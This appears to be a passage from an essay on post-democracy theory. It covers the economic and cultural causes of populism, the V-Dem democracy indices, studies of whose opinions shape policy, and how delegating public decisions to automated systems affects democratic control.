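He also used surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly. Tenants who lost housing benefit because they had a spare bedroom moved towards UKIP. People affected by the cuts became more likely to say that public officials did not care about them and that their vote was unlikely to make a difference.

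The surveys are more convincing than the comparison between districts, because the poorest districts lost the most money and might have moved towards UKIP for other reasons. UKIP's vote is also only a rough guide to the referendum, as millions of Leave voters had never supported the party. Fetzer's working paper described voters' discontent as "strongly and causally associated" with austerity, while the published abstract refers only to "a significant association".

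An elected government chose these cuts, not an unelected body. But all three main parties had promised in 2010 to reduce the deficit, though at different speeds, so someone who wanted no cuts at all had no obvious party to vote for.

Imports had a similar effect. In 2018 Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig compared British regions by how much Chinese competition their industries had faced. Support for Leave was about two percentage points higher where that competition was one standard deviation greater. Pensioners and service workers reacted as well, not only factory workers, which suggests that voters were responding to the decline of their region and not just to their own losses. *The Backlash of Globalization* (Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig, 2021) documents a shift towards protectionism in 23 advanced democracies since the mid-1990s, and attributes it to technology, austerity, immigration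 and cultural concerns as well as trade.

In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) measured how exposed people were to robots in 13 west European countries from 1999 to 2015. A person's current job is a poor guide to exposure, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now drive a van. The researchers therefore estimated which jobs a person with the same skills, age and region would probably have held before robots spread. They combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how quickly the country was installing robots.

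People at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked. The difference is large relative to average support in the sample, which was about 5 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, *We Were The Robots* (2019), found that exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics.

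Stanig told PsyPost he suspects that the decline of trade unions is part of the reason people who lose work to machines vote against immigration. A strong union could have turned the same anger into demands on employers. According to a research summary from the Institute for the Future of Work in London, fear of losing status pushes people towards the radical right, while those already in hardship tend to become apathetic. Apathetic people may not vote at all, so studies that count only populist votes would miss their reaction.

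AI could produce a different pattern, since it also threatens educated office workers, who tend to be culturally liberal. For *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (2026), Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians. The largest group, 37.5 per cent, thought AI would replace workers' skills and make products worse without making them cheaper. People in this group were more likely than those who expected AI to help workers to have voted for Donald Trump in the United States or, in Canada, for the New Democrats, a left-wing party with close ties to unions. The same fear can apparently lead people to support very different parties. However, the survey was done in November 2023, when few people had seen AI do much of their own job.

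### Culture or economics

In *Cultural Backlash* (2019), Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart attribute populism mainly to changing values. As generations who grew up in prosperity replaced older ones, western societies became more liberal about sex, religion and national identity. Social conservatives, once the majority, felt they were losing their country, and many turned to leaders who promised to restore the old order. In the European surveys Norris and Inglehart analysed, cultural attitudes predicted votes for such leaders better than economic circumstances did.

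The political scientist Armin Schäfer reanalysed the data and disagreed. He found only gradual differences in attitudes between generations, and older people were not the most likely to vote for authoritarian populists, which is a problem for a theory about a backlash among the old.

Many studies put economic and cultural variables into one statistical model to see which matter more. *In Search of the Causes of the Globalization Backlash* (Agnolin, Colantone and Stanig, 2024) cautions that an economic shock may itself change people's attitudes.

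Suppose a factory closes in one of two similar towns. The closure raises the share of residents hostile to immigration there from 20 to 60 per cent. In both towns, half of the hostile residents and 5 per cent of the others vote for the radical right.

| | Hostile to immigration | Radical-right vote |
|---|---|---|
| Factory stays open | 20% | 14% |
| Factory closes | 60% | 32% |

The closure has raised the radical-right vote by 18 points. But researchers whose model compares people with the same attitude to immigration will find no difference between the towns and attribute the whole effect to culture.

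The same difficulty affects research on Germany. *How to explain the German East–West divide* found that political distrust, alternative media and populist or nativist attitudes accounted for most of the AfD's greater support in the East, while socioeconomic differences seemed to matter little. The study compares people at one point in time and acknowledges that earlier economic conditions may have shaped those attitudes. Eastern Germany lost much of its industry in the 1990s.

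Timing can help separate the two accounts. If generational change is the cause, attitudes should differ by year of birth, regardless of local economic conditions. If economic shocks matter, attitudes should change after a shock, mainly in the places it hit. *The Economic Determinants of the “Cultural Backlash”* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018) looked for the second pattern in 15 countries between 1988 and 2008, and found that people in regions more exposed to Chinese imports became less supportive of democracy and liberal values.

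Hardship can't fully explain populism either. Crouch observed that the Nordic countries, Austria and the Netherlands had strong xenophobic parties despite their wealth and generous welfare states, while Spain and Portugal, which were poorer and had just been through austerity, had none. He argued that loyalties based on class and religion weaken over time, and that they had had less time to weaken in Spain and Portugal, which became democracies only in the 1970s. Both countries have since developed such parties, Vox in Spain and Chega in Portugal, which is consistent with his explanation if those loyalties weakened soon after he wrote.

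Economic shocks seem to explain fairly well where and when support for the radical right grew, and culture may better explain why discontented voters chose it over the left. The claim that voters are reacting to decisions taken out of politics has had fewer direct tests than either of these explanations.

### What populists did with power

In Poland, the Law and Justice party did give many voters what they wanted. The previous government had raised the pension age to 67 in 2012, arguing that an ageing country had no choice. Law and Justice won the 2015 election and lowered the pension age back to 60 for women and 65 for men. It also introduced a monthly child benefit of 500 złoty that its opponents had called unaffordable. The coalition that defeated it in 2023 kept both policies. By the standard used here, voters had regained some effective control.

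The same populist government used an unelected body to settle a question that it could not safely put to a vote. It took over the Constitutional Tribunal by refusing to seat judges whom the previous parliament had elected and appointing its own. In 2016 parliament rejected a ban on abortion after mass protests. In 2020, at the request of members of parliament, mostly from Law and Justice, the Tribunal outlawed abortion in cases of severe foetal abnormality, which had accounted for nearly all legal abortions. Polls showed that most Poles disagreed with the ruling.

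Viktor Orbán did something similar in Hungary after his Fidesz party won two thirds of the seats in 2010. His government moved private pension savings to the state and ordered cuts in household energy prices, which earlier governments had left more to markets and regulators. It also stopped the Constitutional Court from reviewing most tax and budget laws. In 2013 Orbán's economy minister became governor of the central bank. These powers went to the executive, and Hungarians got no referendum on the new constitution of 2011. That constitution also let a council of three officials block any future budget that failed to reduce the public debt, so a later majority would have less freedom than Orbán had enjoyed.

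Crouch notes that Orbán's two-thirds majority let him change the constitution legally, whereas the Polish government had no such majority. In countries such as Austria, Finland and Norway, populists had governed only as junior partners and could not remake institutions even if they wanted to.

The wider record of populist governments is poor. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied 51 populist presidents and prime ministers who governed between 1900 and 2020. After 15 years, income per head was about 10 per cent lower than they estimated it would have been otherwise, though the estimate may not fully allow for the fact that countries that elect populists are often in trouble already. Courts and other checks on the executive had also usually weakened, which makes it harder for voters to correct a mistake at the next election.

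### Why Crouch changed his view

In 2003 Crouch thought democracy needed shocks from movements that party managers did not control. He thought feminism, environmentalism and xenophobic populism could still provide them, but did not foresee that xenophobic populism would become the leading one. In Carrigan's 2016 interview he agreed that Brexit had disturbed the elites' "cosy circles", but he doubted that movements built on excluding foreigners could strengthen democracy.

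By 2019 he was comparing populists to uninvited guests who burst into a polite conversation. He still thought the interruption could be healthy, because newcomers are rarely invited. Some settle into ordinary politics, as the German Greens did, perhaps too comfortably, since some of their leaders later lobbied for car and energy companies. Others keep insisting that they alone speak for the people, and treat judges, parliaments and opponents as the people's enemies.

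Crouch also came to think that right-wing populism suits established elites better than left-wing populism does. Left-wing populists threaten the wealthy, who fight back. Right-wing populists begin by attacking elites but then redirect the anger towards foreigners, so an elite in serious trouble may accept them as the lesser evil.

Crouch concluded that "rude invaders must be welcome" if they accept the constraints that protect future elections. This is sensible, but it is difficult to decide which constraints those are. A court that stops a government from banning the opposition clearly protects the next election. An independent central bank, which Crouch also counts as a safeguard, mainly protects a policy, and a party that wants to change that policy is not necessarily an enemy of democracy.

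### How populism and technocracy feed each other

In *Technopopulism* (2021), the political scientists Christopher Bickerton and Carlo Invernizzi Accetti argue that populists and technocrats, though they seem opposed, both reject the idea that parties represent different interests and must bargain. Populists claim to know what the people want and technocrats claim to know what works, so neither sees much reason for an opposition. As class and religious loyalties weakened, politicians increasingly combined the two claims. Examples include Blair, Emmanuel Macron and Italy's Five Star Movement, which promised to draw on the expertise of ordinary citizens online.

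Technocracy and populism can also strengthen each other. When experts take decisions, people who disagree have no party to argue for them, and populists gain. If investors or the other parties become afraid of the populists, they turn to experts again. Italy has been through most of this cycle. Mario Monti, an economist, led an unelected cabinet of experts from 2011, and Five Star made its breakthrough at the next election, in 2013. In 2018 it formed a government with the right-wing League under Giuseppe Conte, a law professor who belonged to no party. In 2021 both parties joined a government under Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. Giorgia Meloni's party was the only large one to stay out, and its vote rose from 4 per cent in 2018 to 26 per cent in 2022.

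Italy may be unusual. Mudde thinks nearly all successful populists have another ideology that matters more to them than populism, and he counts Five Star among the few exceptions. Orbán, for example, is a nationalist first, and his voters know what he stands for. When a populist party has firm beliefs, its opponents can organise around different ones, and politics need not become a contest between the people's voice and the experts.

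## Measuring popular control behind intact procedures

Most indices of democracy measure whether elections are free and whether rulers respect the law. If post-democracy theory is right, a country could keep a nearly perfect score on them while its voters lost effective control. Mario Monti's cabinet of experts, for example, took office with the support of Italy's elected parliament, so a measure based on procedures would show little change. But Italians who disliked his budgets had to wait more than a year for an election.

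### What V-Dem scores

The most detailed indices come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based in Gothenburg. Each year it asks experts on each country about specific matters such as censorship and vote buying. Typically five or more experts answer each question, and a statistical model combines their answers, allowing for differences in how strictly they judge.

V-Dem's electoral index has five parts, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials (O), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S) and freedom of expression (E). Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, give the formula:

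½(O × C × A × S × E) + ½(O/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + E/4)

A low score on any one part keeps the product low, while high scores on the other parts can still raise the sum. If the score for clean elections falls to 0.5 and every other score stays at 1, the product is 0.5, the sum is 0.875 and the index is about 0.69.

In the earlier water example, where everyone followed the procedures and bills stayed the same, none of the five parts would change. V-Dem's definition requires elected officials to hold power in practice, but according to V-Dem's (2026) list of indicators, the score for elected officials depends on how a country chooses its leaders, ministers and legislators. It does not cover whether lenders, firms or old contracts limit what those officials can do.

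V-Dem's researchers know about this gap. Coppedge and colleagues distinguish seven principles of democracy and have full indices for five. The majoritarian principle, which is the one closest to effective control, is among the two without a full index. It holds that a majority must be able to "rule and implement their will in terms of policy". The researchers found this impossible to measure fully, so they instead offer an index of whether rival parties control different branches of government.

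The participatory and egalitarian indices come somewhat closer to measuring popular control. Each combines the electoral score with a further component. The participatory component covers civil society, referendums and citizens' initiatives, elected local and regional government, and whether national leaders or local members choose a party's candidates. The egalitarian component covers equal protection of rights, equal access to power, and the distribution of health, education and welfare. One of its questions comes close to Crouch's thesis, since the lowest possible answer is that wealthy people have "a virtual monopoly on political power", according to the University of Bremen's *Power distributed by socioeconomic position*.

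The table gives scores for 2025, with each country's rank among 179 in brackets.

| Country | Electoral index | Egalitarian component | Participatory component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.91 (1) | 0.97 (1) | 0.71 (7) |
| Ireland | 0.89 (6) | 0.87 (24) | 0.63 (31) |
| Switzerland | 0.88 (7) | 0.94 (6) | 0.88 (1) |
| United Kingdom | 0.77 (37) | 0.78 (38) | 0.64 (24) |
| United States | 0.74 (47) | 0.57 (94) | 0.64 (20) |
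| Belarus | 0.16 (155) | 0.77 (44) | 0.14 (165) |

The United States ranks much lower for equality than for elections, which is roughly the pattern a hollowed democracy might show. But unequal schools and hospitals also lower the score on the egalitarian component, regardless of who controls policy. Belarus, a dictatorship, scores almost as high on this component as Britain. V-Dem's full egalitarian index corrects for this by including the electoral score. Its formula gives Belarus about 0.23 and the United States about 0.47. Even the full index measures equality among citizens, who could all be equally powerless.

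### The newest scores and the dispute over expert judgement

The main change in the latest V-Dem data is backsliding in the United States. The country's score on the liberal index, which adds courts, civil liberties and checks on the executive to the electoral score, fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. V-Dem calculates that only 36 of the 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789 involved a larger drop. The score for Congress's ability to check the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61. V-Dem updates its questions about the conduct of elections only in election years, so that part of the 2025 scores is still based on the 2024 election.

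*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that democracy for the average person worldwide is back to its 1978 level, and that 74 per cent of people live in autocracies. These figures weight countries by population, so India and the United States strongly affect them. In a commentary in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call some of its conclusions overstated. When every country counts equally, the average electoral democracy score fell only from 0.485 to 0.483 in 2025. Of the 179 liberal democracy scores, 175 did not change significantly.

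Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) raised a more basic challenge. They suspected that years of gloomy news had made experts rate countries more harshly, so they looked for facts that need little judgement. Governing parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats had if anything fallen. Of the 234 leaders who reached the end of their last permitted term between 2000 and 2018, 60 tried to stay on and 34 succeeded, all in countries that were already authoritarian or partly so. The evidence on the press was mixed, with more journalists in jail but fewer murdered. Little and Meng accepted that leaders might be using subtler methods, but thought that people who claim a global decline should have to prove it.

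V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that subtler methods should be expected. They argue that a clever autocrat avoids stuffing ballot boxes, and that an index which gives term limits the same weight as the right to vote will miss what he does instead. They also checked whether the experts' general pessimism had biased the scores. Such pessimism should lower scores everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 only 32 countries fell significantly, while 11 rose and more than 100 did neither. Scores for censorship fell much more often than scores for elections. Experts can revise their old answers, but fewer than 1.4 per cent had done so for any question in the electoral index, and the revisions were not consistently more pessimistic. Freedom House, an American organisation that publishes its own ratings,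 replied in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that its results differ from Little and Meng's because it uses a wider range of indicators.

In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested the suspicion more directly with an experiment on 334 V-Dem experts, 88 per cent of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide. A random half answered a question about the global trend before one about the country they knew best. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), this half rated their country's democracy at 0.31 on average, against 0.35 in the other group, a difference small enough to be chance. The experts also rated trends in local restaurants, and those asked about world democracy first gave ratings 0.08 lower, a statistically significant difference.

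Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep pessimism about the world from affecting their judgments in their own subject. That may give the experts too much credit. The margin of error for democracy runs from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so an effect as large as the one on restaurants is quite possible. One survey question is also a much weaker influence than years of headlines. Still, V-Dem has the stronger argument, because mood alone can't easily explain why the decline is uneven across countries.

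If post-democracy theory is right, however, both sides measure the wrong thing. Little and Meng's main indicator is whether governments lose elections. In a hollowed democracy, governments might lose more often than before, because dissatisfied voters keep replacing one government with another that follows the same policies.

### Gilens and Page on 1,779 policy questions

A more direct test compares what people want with what their government does. The best-known example is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 national survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a specific policy change, and recorded whether the government made the change within four years.

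They also needed to know what people with different incomes wanted. Income brackets differ between surveys, so Gilens worked out where each bracket fell in the national income distribution. For each question, he fitted a curve relating income to support and used it to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The 50th percentile represented average citizens and the 90th represented economic elites, though a household at the 90th percentile had an income of only about $146,000 in 2012.

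Their regression had this form:

adoption = a + b₁M + b₂R + b₃G + error

Adoption is 1 if the change happened and 0 if not. M is support at the middle of the income distribution, R is support among the affluent, and G is the balance of 43 powerful interest groups for or against the change. Gilens and Page rescaled all three to run from 0 to 1, so each coefficient shows roughly how much the chance of adoption rises as a group goes from its strongest opposition to its strongest support.

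| | Coefficient on its own | Coefficient with all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Considered alone, middle-income support for a policy change seems to matter a good deal, but its effect almost disappears when Gilens and Page's regression compares proposals with equal support from affluent people and interest groups. The government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when one in five affluent people favoured it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four in five did. Gilens and Page concluded that average Americans had a "near-zero" independent influence on policy, and newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy.

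The model explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, so even support from the affluent predicts outcomes poorly. Change is difficult in the American system. When 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, they got it only about 43 per cent of the time.

The study also can't show that popular control has declined, because it treats two decades as one period. Pollsters tend to ask about proposals already under discussion, so an issue that no party will raise probably never enters the data.

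### When the middle wins because the rich agree

Suppose rich and middle-income people agree on 80 of 100 proposals, and somebody gets their way on every one.

| Who decides when they disagree | Rich get their way | Middle get their way | Middle's wins among the 20 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich, always | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| The middle, always | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Each side, half the time | 90 | 90 | 10 |

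Suppose rich and middle-income people agree on 80 out of 100 policies. Even if the rich decide everything, middle-income people get what they want on those 80. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence". A researcher who only counted how often policy matched middle-income opinion might think middle-income people were fairly powerful. To tell whose opinion has more influence, the researcher would need to look at the 20 policies on which the two groups disagree.

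In the real data, majorities of the two groups rarely take opposite sides. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that they agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, or 90 per cent. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. With so few cases the margin of error is about 7 points, so these figures are consistent with anything from equality to a clear advantage for the affluent. They are far from the 100 per cent expected if the affluent always decided. However, the groups' levels of support differed by only about 11 points on average in these cases. Both groups were often close to evenly divided, so an ordinary polling error could put one of them on the wrong side.

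The government adopted about 38 per cent of the proposals that only the affluent supported and nearly the same share of those that only the middle supported, but about 19 per cent of those that only the poor supported.

Omar Bashir had already argued in 2015 that the regression tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people, because their opinions are closely correlated with those of the affluent. Peter Enns argued the same year that the proposals the middle like most are usually also the ones the affluent like most, even when support is higher in one group. Policy therefore ends up about where it would if politicians listened to the middle and ignored the affluent.

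Gilens and Page replied that comparing only majorities discards too much information. If 90 per cent of affluent people and 55 per cent of middle-income people favour a tax cut, the critics count this as agreement, although support is much higher among the affluent. In a separate reply to Enns, Gilens argued that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too will lose it when the rich change their minds. This is a good point about power, but it doesn't fix the problems with the estimate. The American data support a moderate advantage for the affluent and probably a large disadvantage for the poor, but they are too limited to show that middle-income people have no influence.

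### The same pattern in Europe

American campaigns depend heavily on private money, which is an obvious possible explanation for this inequality. If it were the main one, the inequality should be smaller in northern Europe, where campaigns depend less on private money.

Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer compared about 750 German policy proposals from 1980 to 2013 with public opinion. The German parliament's decisions were clearly associated with the preferences of people with high incomes, but not with those of the poor. Wouter Schakel found a similar bias in 291 Dutch proposals from 1979 to 2012, and Mikael Persson found one in Sweden. Ruben Mathisen also found one in about 600 Norwegian proposals going back to the 1960s, even though Norwegian parties get most of their income from the state. When researchers from the four countries pooled their data, the bias appeared under both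 left-wing and right-wing governments.

Campaign donations therefore can't be the whole explanation. Members of parliament are mostly well educated and well paid, and poorer people vote less. Mads Elkjær suggests another possibility, based on Danish economic policy. People with high incomes follow economic news more closely, so their opinions may shift toward what the government was going to do anyway. Their opinions would then predict policy without causing it.

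The newest comparative work finds smaller differences. Persson and Anders Sundell studied a much larger group of countries and found the small advantage described in their title, *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024). Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard reviewed the literature and found that how much inequality a study finds depends a good deal on its statistical model. Studies that try to separate the groups' effects, as Gilens and Page did, tend to find more inequality than studies that look at each group alone.

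### Agreement, influence and control

These studies can confuse agreement, influence and control. A group has agreement when policy matches what it wants, for whatever reason. It has influence when policy would have been different if it had wanted something else. To have control, it must also be able to get its way when those in office would rather refuse.

Agreement between policy and majority opinion is the easiest to measure. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 policies in the American states with majority opinion in each state and found that they matched only about half the time. That rate looks bad for democracy, and the comparison doesn't show why policy and opinion matched when they did.

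Citizens can influence officials without controlling them. In an experiment published in 2016, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help to more than 2,000 Chinese county governments. Officials were more likely to answer when the writer mentioned possible collective action or a complaint to higher authorities, even though citizens could not vote them out. An autocrat who reads opinion polls carefully might even score well in a study of responsiveness, but he could stop reading them at any time.

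A regression like Gilens and Page's is meant to measure influence, but it can't fully separate influence from agreement. It compares different proposals, and the ones middle-income people like may differ in many other ways from the ones they dislike. Evidence of control requires cases in which voters' power changed but most other things stayed the same.

### Designs that come closer to control

Close elections can show whether the choice between parties affects policy. A town where the left won by 20 votes is probably much like one where it lost by 20, so if their policies then diverge, the election result is the likely cause. Per Pettersson-Lidbom found that left-wing majorities in Swedish municipalities taxed and spent 2 to 3 per cent more than right-wing ones. Fernando Ferreira and Joseph Gyourko found that narrowly electing a Democratic rather than a Republican mayor made almost no difference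 to spending in American cities. American mayors may have little freedom to change policy because residents and firms can move to the next suburb. This method cannot show whether voters wanted something that neither party offered.

Referendums let voters decide a specific question, sometimes against the government's wishes. John Matsusaka found that policy on ten prominent issues matched majority opinion more often in American states where citizens can put a law to the vote themselves. But *Stealing the Initiative* (2001), by Elisabeth Gerber and her colleagues, followed several successful Californian initiatives and found that officials seldom carried them out in full. A useful study would therefore check, some years after each referendum, whether officials had carried out the result.

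The best evidence that votes can control policy comes from changes in who can vote. American states gave women the vote at different times, and Grant Miller found that local spending on public health rose soon afterwards and that child deaths fell by 8 to 15 per cent. In Brazil, voters had to write on paper ballots, and poorly educated people often spoiled theirs by mistake. In 1998 the country introduced electronic voting machines only in municipalities with more than 40,500 voters. Thomas Fujiwara showed that the machines greatly reduced the number of invalid votes. States where the machines spread faster shifted more spending towards health care, and less educated mothers there had fewer underweight babies.

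These impressive results are evidence that elections are not always a ceremony. But most democracies enfranchised nearly all adults long ago, so researchers can rarely use this method to test whether popular control has weakened since.

Researchers may be able to test whether delegation limits popular control by studying cases where a government takes a power back. If policy then moves towards what voters wanted, the delegation was probably holding it back. For example, EU rules prevented Britain from cutting value added tax on sanitary products below 5 per cent, although by 2016 Parliament wanted to abolish that tax. Britain did so on 1 January 2021, as soon as the rules stopped applying. If policy stays the same after a government takes a power back, either voters were content or something else is blocking change. One case proves little, and governments choose which powers to take back,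 so researchers would need many cases, including failed attempts.

### Indicators that would detect hollowing

No single number would be enough, but a small set of indicators would make the theory much easier to test.

| What to track | Sign of hollowing | Existing data |
|---|---|---|
| Whether policy follows opinion, by income group | The link weakens for most voters | Several decades for the United States and four European countries, but no regular updates |
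| How much policy changes after a change of government | Less than it used to | Long series on budgets, little on regulation |
| Whether people think they have a say | Fewer do | American surveys since 1952 |
| Legal independence of central banks | Rises, and becomes harder to reverse | Long series for many countries |
| Popular proposals that no likely government offers | More of them | No regular series |
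| Attempts to overrule unelected decision-makers | Fewer attempts, or fewer that last | No general series |

Turnout and party membership have also been tracked for a long time, but they measure participation rather than control. The survey question about having a say comes closer to measuring control, although people can overestimate or underestimate their influence.

Nobody seems to collect the last two indicators systematically, though they are the closest to Crouch's claim. The first of these would not be difficult to build. Suppose pollsters ask about 100 proposals in an election year and 40 have majority support. If 10 of those 40 are missing from the manifestos of all parties with a realistic chance of governing, the indicator is 25 per cent. A rise from 10 to 25 per cent over several decades would be good evidence that voters had lost control of the agenda. The indicator would still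 miss subjects that pollsters never think to ask about.

Recording attempts to overrule decisions would take more work. Researchers would have to list each time a parliament or minister tried to change a decision by a regulator, a lender or a contractor, and check a few years later whether the change had lasted. The same record could cover officials who overrule automated decisions. A low number of attempts would be ambiguous, because politicians might have agreed with the decisions or felt unable to change them. Researchers would therefore also need to note how often politicians publicly disagreed with a decision and then let it stand.

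## What changes when decisions are delegated to automated systems

Governments have used software for decades to apply written rules to tax returns and benefit claims. Systems that learn from past cases, and more recently language models, can do work that used to need an official's judgment. The law often stays the same when they take over that work, as it often did when ministers took over the British Crown's powers, so that history may be a useful guide.

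### One benefit claim, four degrees of automation

Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury applies for disability benefit. An official who read the whole file would grant the claim, but the agency's system classifies the claim as one to refuse. The table shows how the worker could still get the benefit as the agency gives the system a larger role.

| What the system does | Who formally decides | What it takes to grant the claim |
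|---|---|---|
| Summarises the medical file | The official | The official looks beyond the summary |
| Recommends refusal | The official | The official writes a justification and persuades a supervisor |
| Refuses after ten days unless an official objects | The official for ten days, then the agency | The official notices the claim in time and justifies the objection |
| Refuses | The agency | The man appeals, or the agency changes the rule for everyone |

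Delegating decisions to automated systems hardly changes who has formal authority. Even when a system works alone, the law can attribute its decisions to a person. Australian social security law, for example, treats a computer program's decision as the department head's own. But it takes more effort to reach a different outcome from the system's. The biggest change comes when the agency starts sending refusals automatically, because a claim is then refused if an official does nothing, instead of staying undecided. Ministers and parliament keep all their powers, but they don't see individual claims and may learn of a problem only after many people complain.

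The number of claims also affects how carefully officials can review them. If 40 officials each have six hours a day for reviewing and a proper check takes half an hour, they can check 480 claims a day. If the system produces 4,800 recommendations a day, they have three minutes for each, although under the rules they still make the decisions.

Some courts look beyond who formally approved a decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's automated score could itself count as a decision if lenders relied on it heavily.

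### How a system differs from an independent agency

Voters elect neither automated systems nor independent agencies, and ministers don't direct either one case by case. The two differ in most other ways that matter for control.

| | Independent agency | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A statute sets the goal | Designers turn the statute into a precise target |
| Reasons | Officials publish reasons that courts can review | Simple programs can show each step, but learned models often cannot |
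| Named officials | A board and a chair | None, so the people who use it have to answer for it |
| Dismissal | Ministers can usually remove officials only for cause | The agency can switch it off if it has a replacement |
| Speed | Weeks or months for a decision | Thousands of decisions a day |
| Outside dependence | Industry supplies data and staff | A few firms may supply the model itself |
| Taking the work back | A ministry can hire the agency's staff | The people who knew the work may have left |

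An automated system is easier to control than an official in some ways. An auditor can give a program the same claim twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and repeat the test thousands of times in an afternoon. An official would notice the repetition. If the results differ, the agency can correct every future decision at once by changing the program, whereas a minister who wants officials to change their habits has to issue guidance and pay for training, which may not work.

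Automation also spreads mistakes quickly. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases that MiDAS had decided without human involvement and found that 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong.

Inspection also works best for programs with written rules. Ascher (2026) points out in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that a language model's output is partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different days. A precise target also may not be the one parliament wanted. Under Tucker's conditions for delegation, legislators should state a clear goal, but a statute rarely specifies how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one wrongful payment. Someone, possibly a contractor's employee, has to choose that number before the system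 can run.

An agency that builds its work around a supplier's models risks losing them because of a dispute in which it had no part. Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's models arose from a quarrel about military uses but covered every federal agency. A court suspended the order in March 2026 and struck it down in August, according to the technology blog Techdirt.

An agency that delegates decisions to an automated system can manage without it if the agency still has staff who know how to do the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, fear that society as a whole will grow dependent on machines, but delegation need not have that result. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people may keep effective rights to decide, ways to replace the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. An agency can check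 whether it has these by running a department without the system for a week.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy and the lawyers' reply

The philosopher John Danaher thought that automation threatened the legitimacy of government even if it made decisions better. His article "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016) adapts an argument about experts by the American philosopher David Estlund. Estlund argued that even if some people reliably know which political decisions are better, that doesn't entitle them to rule, because others can reasonably refuse to accept their claim to superior knowledge.

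Danaher considered rule by algorithms instead of experts. He argued that if algorithms produce better results, governments will feel pressure to follow them, but citizens will be less able to understand public decisions or take part in them. Governments could keep algorithms out of public decisions, but they would lose the benefits. They could also allow algorithms with safeguards, such as required explanations or human review, but he doubted that people could keep up with complex systems. He thought neither approach was likely to work without sacrificing other things people value.

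Cary Coglianese and David Lehr were much less worried. In "Regulating by Robot" (2017), they argued that American agencies could use machine learning within existing law. Congress may delegate a decision if it supplies a guiding principle, and an algorithm needs a human to specify its goal. When someone claims that a procedure is unfair, courts weigh what that person stands to lose, the risk of error and the cost of a better procedure, which favors a cheap and accurate system. Agencies must also give reasons, but courts often defer to them on technical questions. Coglianese and Lehr thought it should be enough for an agency to explain the algorithm's goal, data and accuracy tests, without reconstructing every calculation.

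Both arguments could be right, since one is about legitimacy and the other about legality. In the benefit example, the agency could tell a court that its system is 95 per cent accurate and that experts tested it properly. The court might be satisfied, but the man would still not know whether the system had misread his doctor's letter. Danaher's comparison somewhat favours officials, though, because their written reasons may also have little to do with why they refused. The practical question is whether someone can find and correct the mistake.

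Language models weaken one part of the lawyers' case. Coglianese and Lehr relied on designers having to define a system's goal mathematically, but an official can now type an instruction in ordinary words, and it might never be saved. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports guidance that leaves American agencies to work out which AI materials they must preserve. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, warn that more efficient rulemaking may be less transparent. Without the instruction, a court can't tell whether an official asked the model for the best policy or for arguments supporting one a minister had already chosen.

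### When a human sign-off changes the outcome

Governments often answer such worries by promising that a human will review the system's work. Older research shows that this review can be a real safeguard or a formality.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about child neglect see a risk score when they decide which families to investigate. A software fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and her colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. Staff could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records.

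From 2014, Polish job centres used an automated system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Researchers who studied the system mentioned lack of time and fear of trouble with supervisors as reasons. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

People do not seem especially inclined to defer to machines. In three Dutch experiments published by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in 2023, participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The last experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and took place shortly after a scandal in which the tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The scandal may have made these participants unusually careful.

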